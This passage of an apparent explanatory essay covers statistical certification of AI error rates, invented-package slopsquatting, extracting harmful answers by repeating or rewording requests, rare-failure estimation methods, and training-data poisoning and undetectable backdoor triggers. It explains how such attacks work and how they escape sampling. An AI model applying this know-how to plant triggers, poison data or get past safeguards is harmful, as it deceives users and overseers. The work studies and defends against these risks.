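OpenAI's attempt at First Proof, an earlier challenge of ten research-level problems, shows how wide this range can be. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, OpenAI thought at least five of its ten proofs were likely correct. OpenAI had been confident about another, but experts judged it incorrect, and several were still under review. Even if the five are correct, the error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Counting only the six proofs with a verdict would put it at one in six, or 17%.

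Suppose a panel samples 300 papers from a very large archive, finds 288 correct and can't classify the other 12. The error rate in the sample is between 0% and 4%. If the panel drops the 12 papers, the upper limit on the archive's error rate is about 1.0% at 95% confidence. If it counts them as errors, the limit is about 6.4%.

The two methods disagree more as the sample grows. The figures in the table hold if the panel still finds no errors and still can't settle 4% of the papers.

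| Papers sampled | Unsettled | Limit if the panel drops them | Limit if it counts them as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 12 | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| 3,000 | 120 | 0.1% | 4.6% |
| 30,000 | 1,200 | 0.01% | 4.2% |

With 30,000 papers, the panel that drops unsettled papers would claim an error rate below one in 10,000, even though it had no verdict on one paper in 25. More sampling reduces the uncertainty due to chance, but not the uncertainty about papers that nobody can settle.

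The exact limits for the 722 manuscripts are somewhat lower, because 300 is a large part of that population. The limit is five wrong manuscripts (0.7%) if the panel drops the 12, and it rises to 42 (5.8%) if the panel counts them as errors.

### Why dropping items is unsafe

Dropping the unsettled papers amounts to assuming that they are wrong as often as the rest. But if they make up 4% of the archive and half of them are wrong, they alone bring the archive's error rate to 2%, twice the limit the panel would report. The 288 clean papers support a narrower claim, that at most about 1.0% of the papers the panel can settle are wrong. This claim is of limited use to readers, because they can't tell which of the uninspected papers the panel could settle.

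Papers that are hard to check are probably wrong more often than easy ones. A long argument with many special cases gives the model more chances to make a mistake and the inspector more chances to get lost. Bad writing can also hide a gap in the argument.

Lean proofs are the clearest example. Nobody can formalise a faulty proof in Lean without first repairing the fault. If OpenAI tried to formalise every result, the faulty proofs would tend to be among those without a Lean proof, and a panel that dropped all such papers would find almost no mathematical errors, however many the archive contained. A Lean proof may also be missing for harmless reasons, such as a lack of time or a field whose basic objects nobody has yet defined in Lean. Time may not be the main obstacle for the model, at least on problems that get a lot of attention. OpenAI said its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which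 describe how fluids move, took about 88 hours to develop and another 17 to formalise and verify, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

### When the strict rule makes a certificate impossible

Counting unsettled papers as errors is safe for the person who relies on the certificate. If the papers the panel judged correct are in fact correct, every wrong paper is either one the panel found wrong or one it couldn't settle, so an upper limit on those two groups together is also an upper limit on the errors.

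But the rule can reject an archive with no errors in it. If the panel can't settle 4% of the papers, no sample size will let it certify an error rate below 4%. To certify an error rate below 1% with a sample of 300, the panel must settle every paper and find no errors. The chance of drawing 300 papers that it can settle is 0.96^300, or about five in a million. More than half of the main results in the 722 manuscripts have no Lean proof, so the outcome for that archive would depend almost entirely on how many of the proofs of those results specialists could follow.

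The panel can reduce the problem by examining the unsettled papers more thoroughly. If specialists settle 10 of the 12 and find one wrong, the sample contains one error and two unsettled papers, and the strict limit falls from 6.4% to 2.6%. The panel should decide before it starts how much work to put into each paper, so that it can't stop as soon as the result suits it.

The panel could also assume that no more than, say, half of the unsettled papers are wrong. That is reasonable if specialists have settled similar papers in the past and found about that share to be wrong. Without such evidence, the certificate rests on a guess, and the panel should publish both bounds so that readers can make their own assumption.

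### Rules in use

Under ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, financial auditors who can't apply their planned procedure to a sampled item first look for a suitable alternative. If there isn't one, they must treat the item as a misstatement, or as a deviation if they are testing whether the company follows its own controls. A lost invoice therefore counts against the company. Auditors may replace an item only if the procedure doesn't apply to it, as with a cheque that the company properly cancelled. The rule prevents a company from improving its result by losing the documents behind its worst transactions. Some election auditors treat missing ballots in a similar way.

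A test of AI models on engineering problems also counts missing answers as failures. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models descriptions of beams and spinning disks, some of them physically impossible, such as a beam loaded beyond the point of collapse. A model should reject the impossible ones. If a call produced no gradable reply, the researchers counted it as a failure to reject.

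For Gemini 4 Argon, the result depends heavily on the rule for counting missing answers. Of 20 impossible beams, it rejected three, accepted two and gave no answer for 15, in ten cases because it reached the 45-minute time limit. Its rejection rate is 15% by Yang and Wang's rule and 60% if the missing answers are left out. The bounds are 15% if all the missing answers are treated as acceptances and 90% if all are treated as rejections. The missing answers were also far from random, since the model failed to answer for only four of the 20 solvable beams.

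The cautious way to count a timed-out call depends on the claim. When an engineer relies on the model to catch impossible designs, a timeout should count as a failure because it gives the engineer no help. If the engineer is worried that the model will approve an impossible design, a timeout does no harm, and the relevant figure is two approvals in 20.

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, excluded missing verdicts instead. Twelve models attempted mathematical word problems in 11 languages, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers. Beesetty dropped 60 of the 2,376 records, mostly because the judge had returned an empty form. This hardly changes the overall result, because the share of wrong answers is between 65.1% and 67.6% whatever the dropped records contained.

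But 28 of the 60 missing records belonged to one model, Qwen2.5-32b. It got 108 of its remaining 170 answers wrong, an error rate of 63.5%. With the missing records included, the rate could be from 54.5% to 68.7%. In the published results, the model falls between two DeepSeek models with error rates of 59.4% and 65.7%, and the missing records could move it past either one. Beesetty attributes the missing records to faults in the software, not in the models. That would justify excluding them if they were unrelated to the answers, but their concentration in one model makes this doubtful. The paper gives the number of records for each model, so readers can calculate the bounds.

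### Why an inspector has no verdict

Inspectors sometimes can't classify an output because evidence is missing. An auditor can't check a payment without the invoice, and a mathematician can't check a proof that relies on an unpublished lemma. A more skilled inspector wouldn't help, because someone has to obtain the evidence first. If the producer was supposed to supply it, the strict rule gives the producer a reason to do so.

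In other cases all the evidence is there, but the inspector lacks the skill or time to judge it. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a senior colleague had tried to read one of the 722 manuscripts, on a problem he had long found interesting. He found the text so unclear that he would have rejected it at once as a journal reviewer (24tv.ua, *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, 2026). A journal has good reason to reject an unreadable paper, but the theorem may still be true, so an inspector estimating the error rate still can't count the paper as correct or incorrect.

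Lee also asked ChatGPT, using GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the prominent results and got the reply that it was a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. A panel can't use that answer as a verdict without knowing how often the model is right about proofs of this kind. The panel could pass the paper to a better-qualified reader or ask for a Lean proof. If neither is possible, it has to leave the paper unsettled.

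Competent inspectors may also disagree because the standard is vague. Beesetty's study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Native speakers and the automated judge agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct (0.932), but only slightly more than chance (0.093) on whether a wrong answer showed "compositional collapse", meaning that the model had identified an important detail and then dropped or misused it.

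Most of the disagreement came from the instructions. A second group of native speakers, using the same definition and example as the first group, agreed with the first group fairly well (0.659). When Beesetty gave the judge those instructions word for word, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636. These three figures leave out 21 of 142 cases that the second group marked "Unclear", so they cover only the clearer cases.

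Another problem was that half of the wrong answers showed signs of more than one type of failure. The program assigned each answer to the first type that fitted, so the share of failures attributed to compositional collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, depending on the order in which the program tested the types. More answers or better inspectors would not narrow that range, because someone still has to decide what to do with answers that fit more than one type.

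Disagreement can also point to a faulty test item. In one round of two problems, the judge reported compositional collapse 4.18 times as often as the native speakers did, compared with 1.17 times elsewhere. The Bengali and Chinese translations were missing an essential clause, so the models were solving a different problem from the one the reference answer addressed, and no verdict on their reasoning would have been fair.

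In mathematics, the most important ambiguity is what counts as an error. OpenAI's first corrections amount to three errors in the 722 manuscripts if only withdrawn papers count, and as many as 17, or 2.4%, if every flaw that led to a revision counts. Before drawing its sample, a panel would have to decide whether to count a gap that the author can repair, and whether to count a correct proof of an already known theorem. Otherwise two careful panels could read the same 300 papers, agree about all the mathematics and still issue different certificates.

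## Errors tied to particular requests, and people who exploit them

Suppose the electricity company also runs a chatbot on its website. The language model behind it chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one day and a bad one the next. Every request x therefore has its own failure probability, p(x), the share of answers that would be bad if people sent it over and over. This probability might be one in a million for a question about opening hours and one in two for a question about a withdrawn tariff.

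A random sample of the chatbot's traffic estimates an average of these probabilities, in which each request counts in proportion to how often customers send it:

average error rate = sum over all requests of (share of traffic × p(x))

Two chatbots can have the same average error rate, say 0.01%, and carry very different risks. One gives a bad answer 0.01% of the time whatever the request, while the other always fails on one request in 10,000 and never fails on the rest. A reviewer who reads 300 random answers from either chatbot has a 97% chance of finding no bad ones, but anyone who knows a request that the second chatbot fails on will get a bad answer on the first try.

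The average error rate limits how common such requests can be. If it is below 1%, requests that fail at least half the time make up less than 2% of traffic, because otherwise they alone would raise the average to at least 1%. That is reassuring for a typical customer, but a person looking for a failure needs to find only one such request.

People can also repeat a request until it fails. If the chatbot generates each answer afresh, the chance of at least one bad answer in k attempts is

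1 − (1 − p(x))^k

If request x gets a bad answer with probability p(x), the chance of at least one bad answer in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p(x))^n, or one minus the chance of a clean sample. By the rule of three, about 3/p(x) attempts give a 95% chance of getting a bad answer. If a request fails only 0.01% of the time, a person who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

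Testers who want to estimate the average error rate gain little from repeating a request, because answers to the same request tend to be right or wrong together. But if they send each request only once, they can't tell a request that fails every time from one that happened to fail.

### Invented software packages

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made code that they install from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. When language models write code, they sometimes name packages that don't exist. Normally the installation fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. But anyone can upload a package under an unused name, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for a model to recommend it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

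In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of code. They then collected the names of the packages the code needed, mostly by asking the models for them. Of 2.23 million names, 19.7% were invented. The rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open ones.

To test whether the invented names recurred, they took 500 Python prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. If a name appeared in all ten runs, we can be 95% confident that the prompt produces it at least 74% of the time. If it appeared in none, we can be equally confident that the prompt produces it less than 26% of the time. Most of the prompts therefore produced their invented name either usually or only occasionally.

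The 43% is the share of repeat failures among the risky prompts that the test found, and the share among all risky prompts could be much lower. A test with one answer per prompt is more likely to find prompts that fail more often. If 1,000 prompts always produce an invented name and 100,000 others do so 1% of the time, the test will find about 1,000 of each kind, even though the prompts that always fail are only about 1% of the total. An attacker who queries a model to look for invented names will also find a disproportionate number that the model produces repeatedly.

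### Why recurrence matters to an attacker

An attacker's success depends on how many people receive the registered name and install the package without checking. Two models might each invent 5% of the package names they give, or 50,000 in a million. If one model makes up a new name every time, registering a name after it has appeared will catch nobody else, while the other might repeat the same 50 names 1,000 times each. A random sample of either model's output would show the same error rate.

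In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran each prompt from the 2024 study once on five newer models and checked the names against the live registries.

| Model | Share of package names invented | Share of answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
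| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini is the worst model in the first column and the best in the second because it refused or returned no usable code for 32% of prompts. All five models are close to the 3.6% of GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of 2024. That comparison is rough, since Churilov took names from install commands and import statements in the code rather than asking the models to list them.

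All five models produced the same 104 of the 2,282 invented names. These are less than 5% of the names but account for 42% of the times that a model gave an invented name (2,699 of 6,363). Some concentration follows from the definition, because a name that all five models produce has to appear at least five times. But these names appeared 26 times each on average, and the others fewer than twice. An attacker who registered one of the 104 could reach users of several companies' models. The registries already block some of these names. PyPI's security team told Churilov that only 41 of the more than 100 Python names on an earlier version of the list could still be registered under its rules.

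The average rate also depends on what users ask and how the inspector counts inventions. GPT-5.4-mini invented 1.5% of package names in answers to long-popular questions from Stack Overflow, a programmers' forum, and 6.3% for tasks based on recently popular packages. Churilov's earlier versions had counted some correct import statements as inventions, and fixing this and smaller mistakes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models writing Python had an average rate of 24.7%. Counting modules that come with Python as invented packages would have raised it to 32.3%.

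### Documented cases

The best-known cases are demonstrations by security researchers. Bar Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models and found that they repeatedly recommended a nonexistent package called huggingface-cli. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that Lanyado published a harmless package under that name and recorded 30,000 downloads in three months. The security company Aikido adds that Alibaba had copied the faulty install command into the public instructions for one of its projects.

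In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido registered the package name react-codeshift, which a model had apparently blended from the names of two real packages. The programming site DZone reports that the name spread to 237 code repositories through copied instructions for AI agents, and that agents tried to install the package. Much of this account comes from Aikido, which sells protection against such attacks. DZone also lists a malicious package called unused-imports, but its name is so close to that of a real package that programmers could confuse the two themselves.

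Churilov found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%, within about six months. One package contained malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, and some may belong to researchers or defenders. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed as malware.

The list of names that all five models invented was accidentally public during those six months. Only one of the 104 names was registered, a rate no higher than for the unpublished names. This is weak evidence that publication is harmless, because the main comparison could reliably detect a rise from 1% only if the rate reached about 10.5%.

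A company doesn't need to sample to find invented package names, because a program can look up every name in the registry. But once an attacker registers an invented name, the registry lists it like any other package, so the lookup detects none of the names that have become dangerous. Spracklen and colleagues consider a list of known good packages more effective, though blunt and in constant need of updating. Models' repetition of the same invented names helps defenders as well as attackers, because a registry can find the most common ones and block them.

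### Ten thousand answers to each request

Slopsquatters wait for other people to send the requests, but someone who wants harmful content from a chatbot can send the request themselves and keep trying. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured what repeated attempts can achieve. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety test, and added no tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. From each of five models, they collected one answer to each request, then another 10,000, and had a judge model mark the harmful ones.

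| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in how the model generated the answers as well as in how many it generated. For the single answer, it always chose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so repeating the request would have produced the same text. For the 10,000 answers, it chose each token at random in proportion to the probabilities, as chatbots usually do. One random answer per request would have been a better baseline, because only the number of answers would then have differed.

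The 74% is also easy to mistake for a failure rate. If four-fifths of the requests had a failure probability of 0.03% and the rest never failed, sampling 10,000 answers per request would produce at least one harmful answer for about 76% of the requests, but only about one answer in 4,000 would be harmful. Sampling one answer per request would estimate that average correctly but would not show how many requests a persistent user could exploit. It could also rank models wrongly. Llama-3.1-8B looked at least as safe as Qwen2.5-7B with only a few answers per request, but looked worse after 1,000.

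All five models are small and openly available, and none reasons at length before answering. The percentages may not hold for large commercial models, whose operators can also add filters and limit how often a person can try.

### False alarms among 10,000 answers

With so many answers, even a very accurate judge can produce a false result. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful. The chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 answers to a request is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. The model would appear to fail on 63% of the requests, which is almost exactly the result for Qwen2.5-7B.

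The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge is better than this. If all of Olmo's marked answers were false alarms, spread evenly over the requests, the judge's false-alarm rate would be about 2 in 100,000. Assuming the same rate for the other models, a cautious estimate is that about 68% of requests drew a truly harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, 56% from Qwen2.5-7B and 11% from Phi-4. The main finding would still hold for Llama and Qwen, but most of Phi-4's failures could be false alarms.

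This argument holds only if the judge is equally reliable on every model's answers, which is doubtful. A judge is probably less likely to misread a one-line refusal than a long answer that discusses the subject and then declines to help. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, but they don't report having people check the judgments. One of the few answers they print scored 0.75, the lowest score that counts as harmful. It warned that the activity was illegal but then offered general steps. That looks like a real failure, but a few examples can't establish the judge's error rate.

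A proper check would take fairly little work. For each request with marked answers, people can read those answers until they find one that is truly harmful. Llama-3.1-8B has about 230 such requests, so a small team could settle the question in a few days. They wouldn't need to show directly that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 harmless answers with none marked by the judge. They would still not know how many harmful answers the judge had missed, so the true percentages could also be higher.

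### Importance sampling

Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, and 10,000 is still too few to measure a failure probability of one in a million. Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, an established method for estimating the probability of rare events. They drew answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then corrected the estimate for the alteration.

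The correction multiplies each harmful answer by a weight:

weight = (probability that the original model writes this answer) / (probability that the altered model writes it)

The estimate of p(x) is the sum of the weights of the harmful answers, divided by the number of answers drawn. A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so a program can calculate both probabilities exactly by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

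Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer one time in 10,000 and the altered version does so one time in five. In the simplest case, every harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely under the altered version, so each has a weight of 1/2,000. Among 500 answers from the altered version, about 100 will be harmful. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct probability. A tester who drew 500 answers from the original model instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

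A few very large weights can dominate the estimate, and this problem gets worse the more the alteration changes the model. Angell and colleagues weakened the model's internal tendency to refuse, then blended the altered version with the original to keep it close to the original. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings that gave the most stable estimates. The results generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

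The reference used to check the method is itself imprecise for rare failures. If one of 10,000 sampled answers is harmful, the 95% interval for the true probability runs from about 0.0003% to 0.06%. The comparison also left out requests with no harmful answer in the 10,000, so it could not test the method where failures are rarest. Some published estimates, including one of five in a trillion, are far too low for ordinary sampling to confirm.

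Importance sampling can also miss failures that the altered version rarely produces. If half of the harmful probability came from answers that the altered version almost never writes, 500 draws would usually contain none of them, and the estimate would be half the true value. The agreement with ordinary sampling is some evidence against this, but only for failures common enough to appear in 10,000 answers. Because both methods used the same judge, their agreement is not evidence that the judge is right. Testers also need access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

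### Rewording the request

A more efficient way to estimate p(x) let Angell and colleagues test how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings each for 309 of the harmful requests, none meant to trick the target models. For one request, about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimates varied widely with the wording.

| Model | Estimated failure probability, original wording | Highest estimate among 25 rewordings |
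|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | about 1 in a million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 1 in 8 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

Someone who kept repeating the original request to Phi-4 would need about three million attempts for a 95% chance of success. Someone who had the 25 rewordings but didn't know which was best could send each one once and have at least a 19% chance. If a company made its chatbot always choose the most probable answer, people would gain nothing by repeating a request, but they could still reword it.

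The highest of 25 estimates will tend to be too high, because picking the highest favours estimates with upward errors. To guard against this, Angell and colleagues took a subset of 100 requests and generated fresh answers from the models, 100 to the original and 100 to the worst rewording of each. With the rewording, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. Rewording therefore does increase harmful answers by the judge's standard, even if individual estimates are inflated.

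Some of the rewordings also changed the request. In one original request, the user wants to trick a shop into giving a refund. The rewording leaves out the trick and asks for help to proceed legally, which a model might reasonably be more willing to answer. Angell and colleagues found the rewordings generally equivalent in meaning, but part of the increase may have occurred because some requests became milder.

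### Forecasting the worst request

Nobody can test every request that people will send. Testers can instead try to forecast the highest failure probability among future requests from the ones they have tested. Let F(t) be the share of requests whose failure probability is at most t. If n new requests arrive independently from the same source, the chance that at least one of them has a failure probability above t is

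1 − F(t)^n

If one request in 10,000 fails more than half the time, for instance, 10,000 new requests have a 63% chance of including one.

A modest test provides little evidence about large n. If testers try 2,300 requests and find none above t, the rule of three still allows up to 0.13% of requests to be above t. At that rate, the next 1,000 requests would have a 73% chance of including at least one. To estimate the risk over millions of requests, testers have to extrapolate beyond what they have observed.

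Testers can estimate failure probabilities higher than any in their test with extreme-value theory, which engineers use to estimate floods higher than any on record. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three known families of curves. Testers can fit such a curve to the highest failure probabilities in their test and extend it. In 2025, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic applied this approach to language models. According to Angell and colleagues, measuring p(x) would have required sampling too many answers, so Jones and colleagues used the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful text written in advance. A model can give a harmful answer in many other words, so this probability may be far below the true failure probability.

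The forecast also holds only if future requests come from the same source as the tested ones, and the worst unseen requests continue the pattern of the worst tested ones. The first condition fails when people start searching for weaknesses or sharing wording that exploits them. The second fails if some requests cause a kind of error that didn't appear in the test.

Angell and colleagues used their direct estimates of p(x), without the fitted curves. They randomly split their 7,725 rewordings, using 30% to make the forecasts and 70% to check them, and the forecasts were accurate. But the dataset contains 25 rewordings of each original request. If they assigned each rewording separately, nearly all 309 originals had rewordings in both parts. The test would then show that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting the risk from new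 requests.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) proposes RareTrap, a method that doesn't need access to the model's internal workings. A program uses a second, openly available model to turn random numbers into prompts. It sends a batch to the model under test and scores how severe each answer is. It keeps the prompts that produced the worst answers, makes small changes to them, and discards any change that brings the score back below the batch's threshold. It then repeats the process with a higher threshold.

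The probability of a severe answer is the product of the shares kept at each stage. If three rounds each keep the worst tenth, and 40% of the final batch exceeds the target threshold, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or one in 2,500. Eshra and colleagues report estimates from as few as 200 answers. They tested ten open models for extremely long answers and endless repetition, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for extremely long answers only. A program can measure length and repetition without a judge.

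The result is a probability under the artificial collection of prompts that the second model defines, and it changes when testers use a different second model. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a common yardstick for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. The method works best when severity rises gradually, as length does. If a model behaves perfectly until a prompt contains one exact phrase, the earlier rounds find no milder failures to guide the search.

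Wu and Hilton (2024) ran into the same difficulty with importance sampling over prompts in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often very small models would produce a particular token when the true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Methods that searched for prompts likely to produce the token did best, using about 65,000 runs of the model per estimate. But such a method probably returns zero if the search finds no failing prompt, even when one exists.

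Wu and Hilton also tried a method that does not require finding a prompt that produces the rare token. They recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, split each record into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part, which turned n real records into n² artificial ones. Their estimate is the share of these artificial records that would lead to the rare token, assuming that the two parts vary independently. The method beat ordinary sampling but was less accurate than searching, and they tested it only on models with up to four layers. No one has yet shown that it works on a full-sized model, or on a failure that someone has deliberately hidden behind a trigger.

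## Models with planted triggers

Invented package names and stray harmful answers are accidental errors that an attacker can only look for. An attacker who can influence a model's training can instead create an error and choose what sets it off. Security researchers call this a backdoor. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger, and then does what the attacker wants.

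Suppose a dishonest contractor trained the electricity company's chatbot to approve any refund if the customer's message contains a certain reference number. In September a reviewer reads 300 random conversations out of 100,000 and finds nothing wrong, so the company certifies that at most about 1% of September's conversations were bad. This is true, because none of them were bad. But in October the contractor's friends start sending the reference number, and the chatbot approves every refund they request.

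Let q be the share of messages that contain the trigger. By the clean-sample formula, a random sample of n messages misses all of them with probability

(1 − q)^n

In September q was zero, so this probability is 1 for every n. The company could have read all 100,000 conversations without finding the problem. From October the attacker sets q, and can keep it low:

| Triggered messages among 100,000 | Chance that a random sample of 300 misses them all |
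|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 97% |
| 100 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 5% |

The September certificate doesn't cover October's traffic. The company changed neither the model nor its instructions, but the population changed because people began to send something they had never sent before.

### How few documents were enough

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Poisoning means planting harmful documents in that training data. Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%, which is an unrealistic amount for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the percentage matters. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute conducted the study jointly.

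Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Poisoning 0.1% of that text would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

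In a second set of experiments, a partly trained model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. Its success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data. This behaviour and the one in the first set are harmless, and researchers can measure both without further training. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

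The study also tested a more serious behaviour in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo learned to comply with harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data grew a hundredfold. The Llama model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and it mostly refused those with a similar-looking phrase too, so phrases close to the trigger would give little guidance to a search like RareTrap's.

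### Whether triggers survive later training

Souly and colleagues did not test whether a trigger planted in the initial training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean text, the model switched to German less reliably, so it was possible that ordinary development would remove such triggers before anyone used the model.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained small models on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted trigger was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice. The table gives the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the finished agent issued that command at least once in 32 attempts. The results are for the more effective of two ways of writing the poisoned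 documents.

| Model size | Trigger made of ordinary text | Trigger made of rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These shares can be much higher than the chance of success on a single attempt, as with the repeated harmful requests. If all prompts were alike, an 8% chance per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7%.

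The poisoned agents never issued the command on a test set of ordinary tasks, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts on versions of the attack prompts without the trigger. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. A tester who sampled ordinary tasks or measured general ability would have had no reason to suspect the poisoning.

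The ordinary-text trigger was wording that would occur naturally in one particular organisation's work. For such a trigger, q is close to zero across all traffic but may be high for that customer. A simple random sample of all traffic would probably miss the triggered requests, while a sample stratified by customer could include some quite soon. Stratifying by customer doesn't help with rare-character triggers, because those characters appear only when the attacker inserts them.

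Larger models were more vulnerable in these experiments, but the trend may not be general. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), one simple kind of trigger kept up to 91% of its effect after later fine-tuning in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only 4% in one with 1.5 billion. A more elaborate kind kept almost all of its effect at every size tested. All these models are very small by current standards, and nobody has published a comparable test on a leading commercial model.

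### Triggers that no efficient test can find

A tester who suspects a trigger can search for it by trying unusual inputs or examining the model's internal workings, rather than waiting for it to appear in a sample. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some triggers would escape any practical search if certain standard cryptographic assumptions are true.

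In one example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. The bank tests the program on a random sample of past applications and finds it accurate. But the firm has built the program so that a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the loan amount, gets it approved, and it sells these changes to applicants. Random sampling misses this because the past applications include practically no altered ones.

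The proof relies on digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check. If the trigger is a valid signature, finding it without the key means forging one. If only one of 2^128 possible strings works, a billion guesses a second for a century would find it with a probability of about one in 10^20. The theorem also rules out cleverer searches that are efficient, meaning that their computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

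If one-way functions exist, a malicious trainer can add a trigger to any classifier so that no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered and original versions differ. One-way functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but secure digital signatures would be impossible without them. Someone who could read the program might still notice that it contains a signature check, and would then know that a trigger was possible but be unable to produce it.

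A second theorem describes a trigger that lacks even that clue, but only in certain simple networks that start from randomly generated features. The trainer uses the agreed data and method and tampers only with the random numbers. An inspector who has every weight and all the training data still can't tell the result from an honestly trained model, assuming that some long-studied problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept. They did not show that it works for the far larger networks behind language models.

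If triggered inputs made up a noticeable share of ordinary data, a tester could find one by sampling. An undetectable trigger's share must therefore be practically zero, so this kind of attack requires a value of q like the September one in the chatbot example.

The bank can defend itself without finding the trigger. It could require the firm to prove that it followed the agreed procedure, using random numbers from a trusted source. It could also add random noise to several copies of each application and average the program's decisions on them, which disrupts a trigger if the bank knows roughly how large a change the trigger needs. More training is less dependable, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can build any network so that the standard training method leaves it unchanged.

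### What a defender can reconstruct

The theorems concern a trainer who controls how the model is built. Someone who can only slip documents into the training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that such a person can't achieve the same secrecy if the rule that defines the trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, which mark whether each example shows the bad behaviour.

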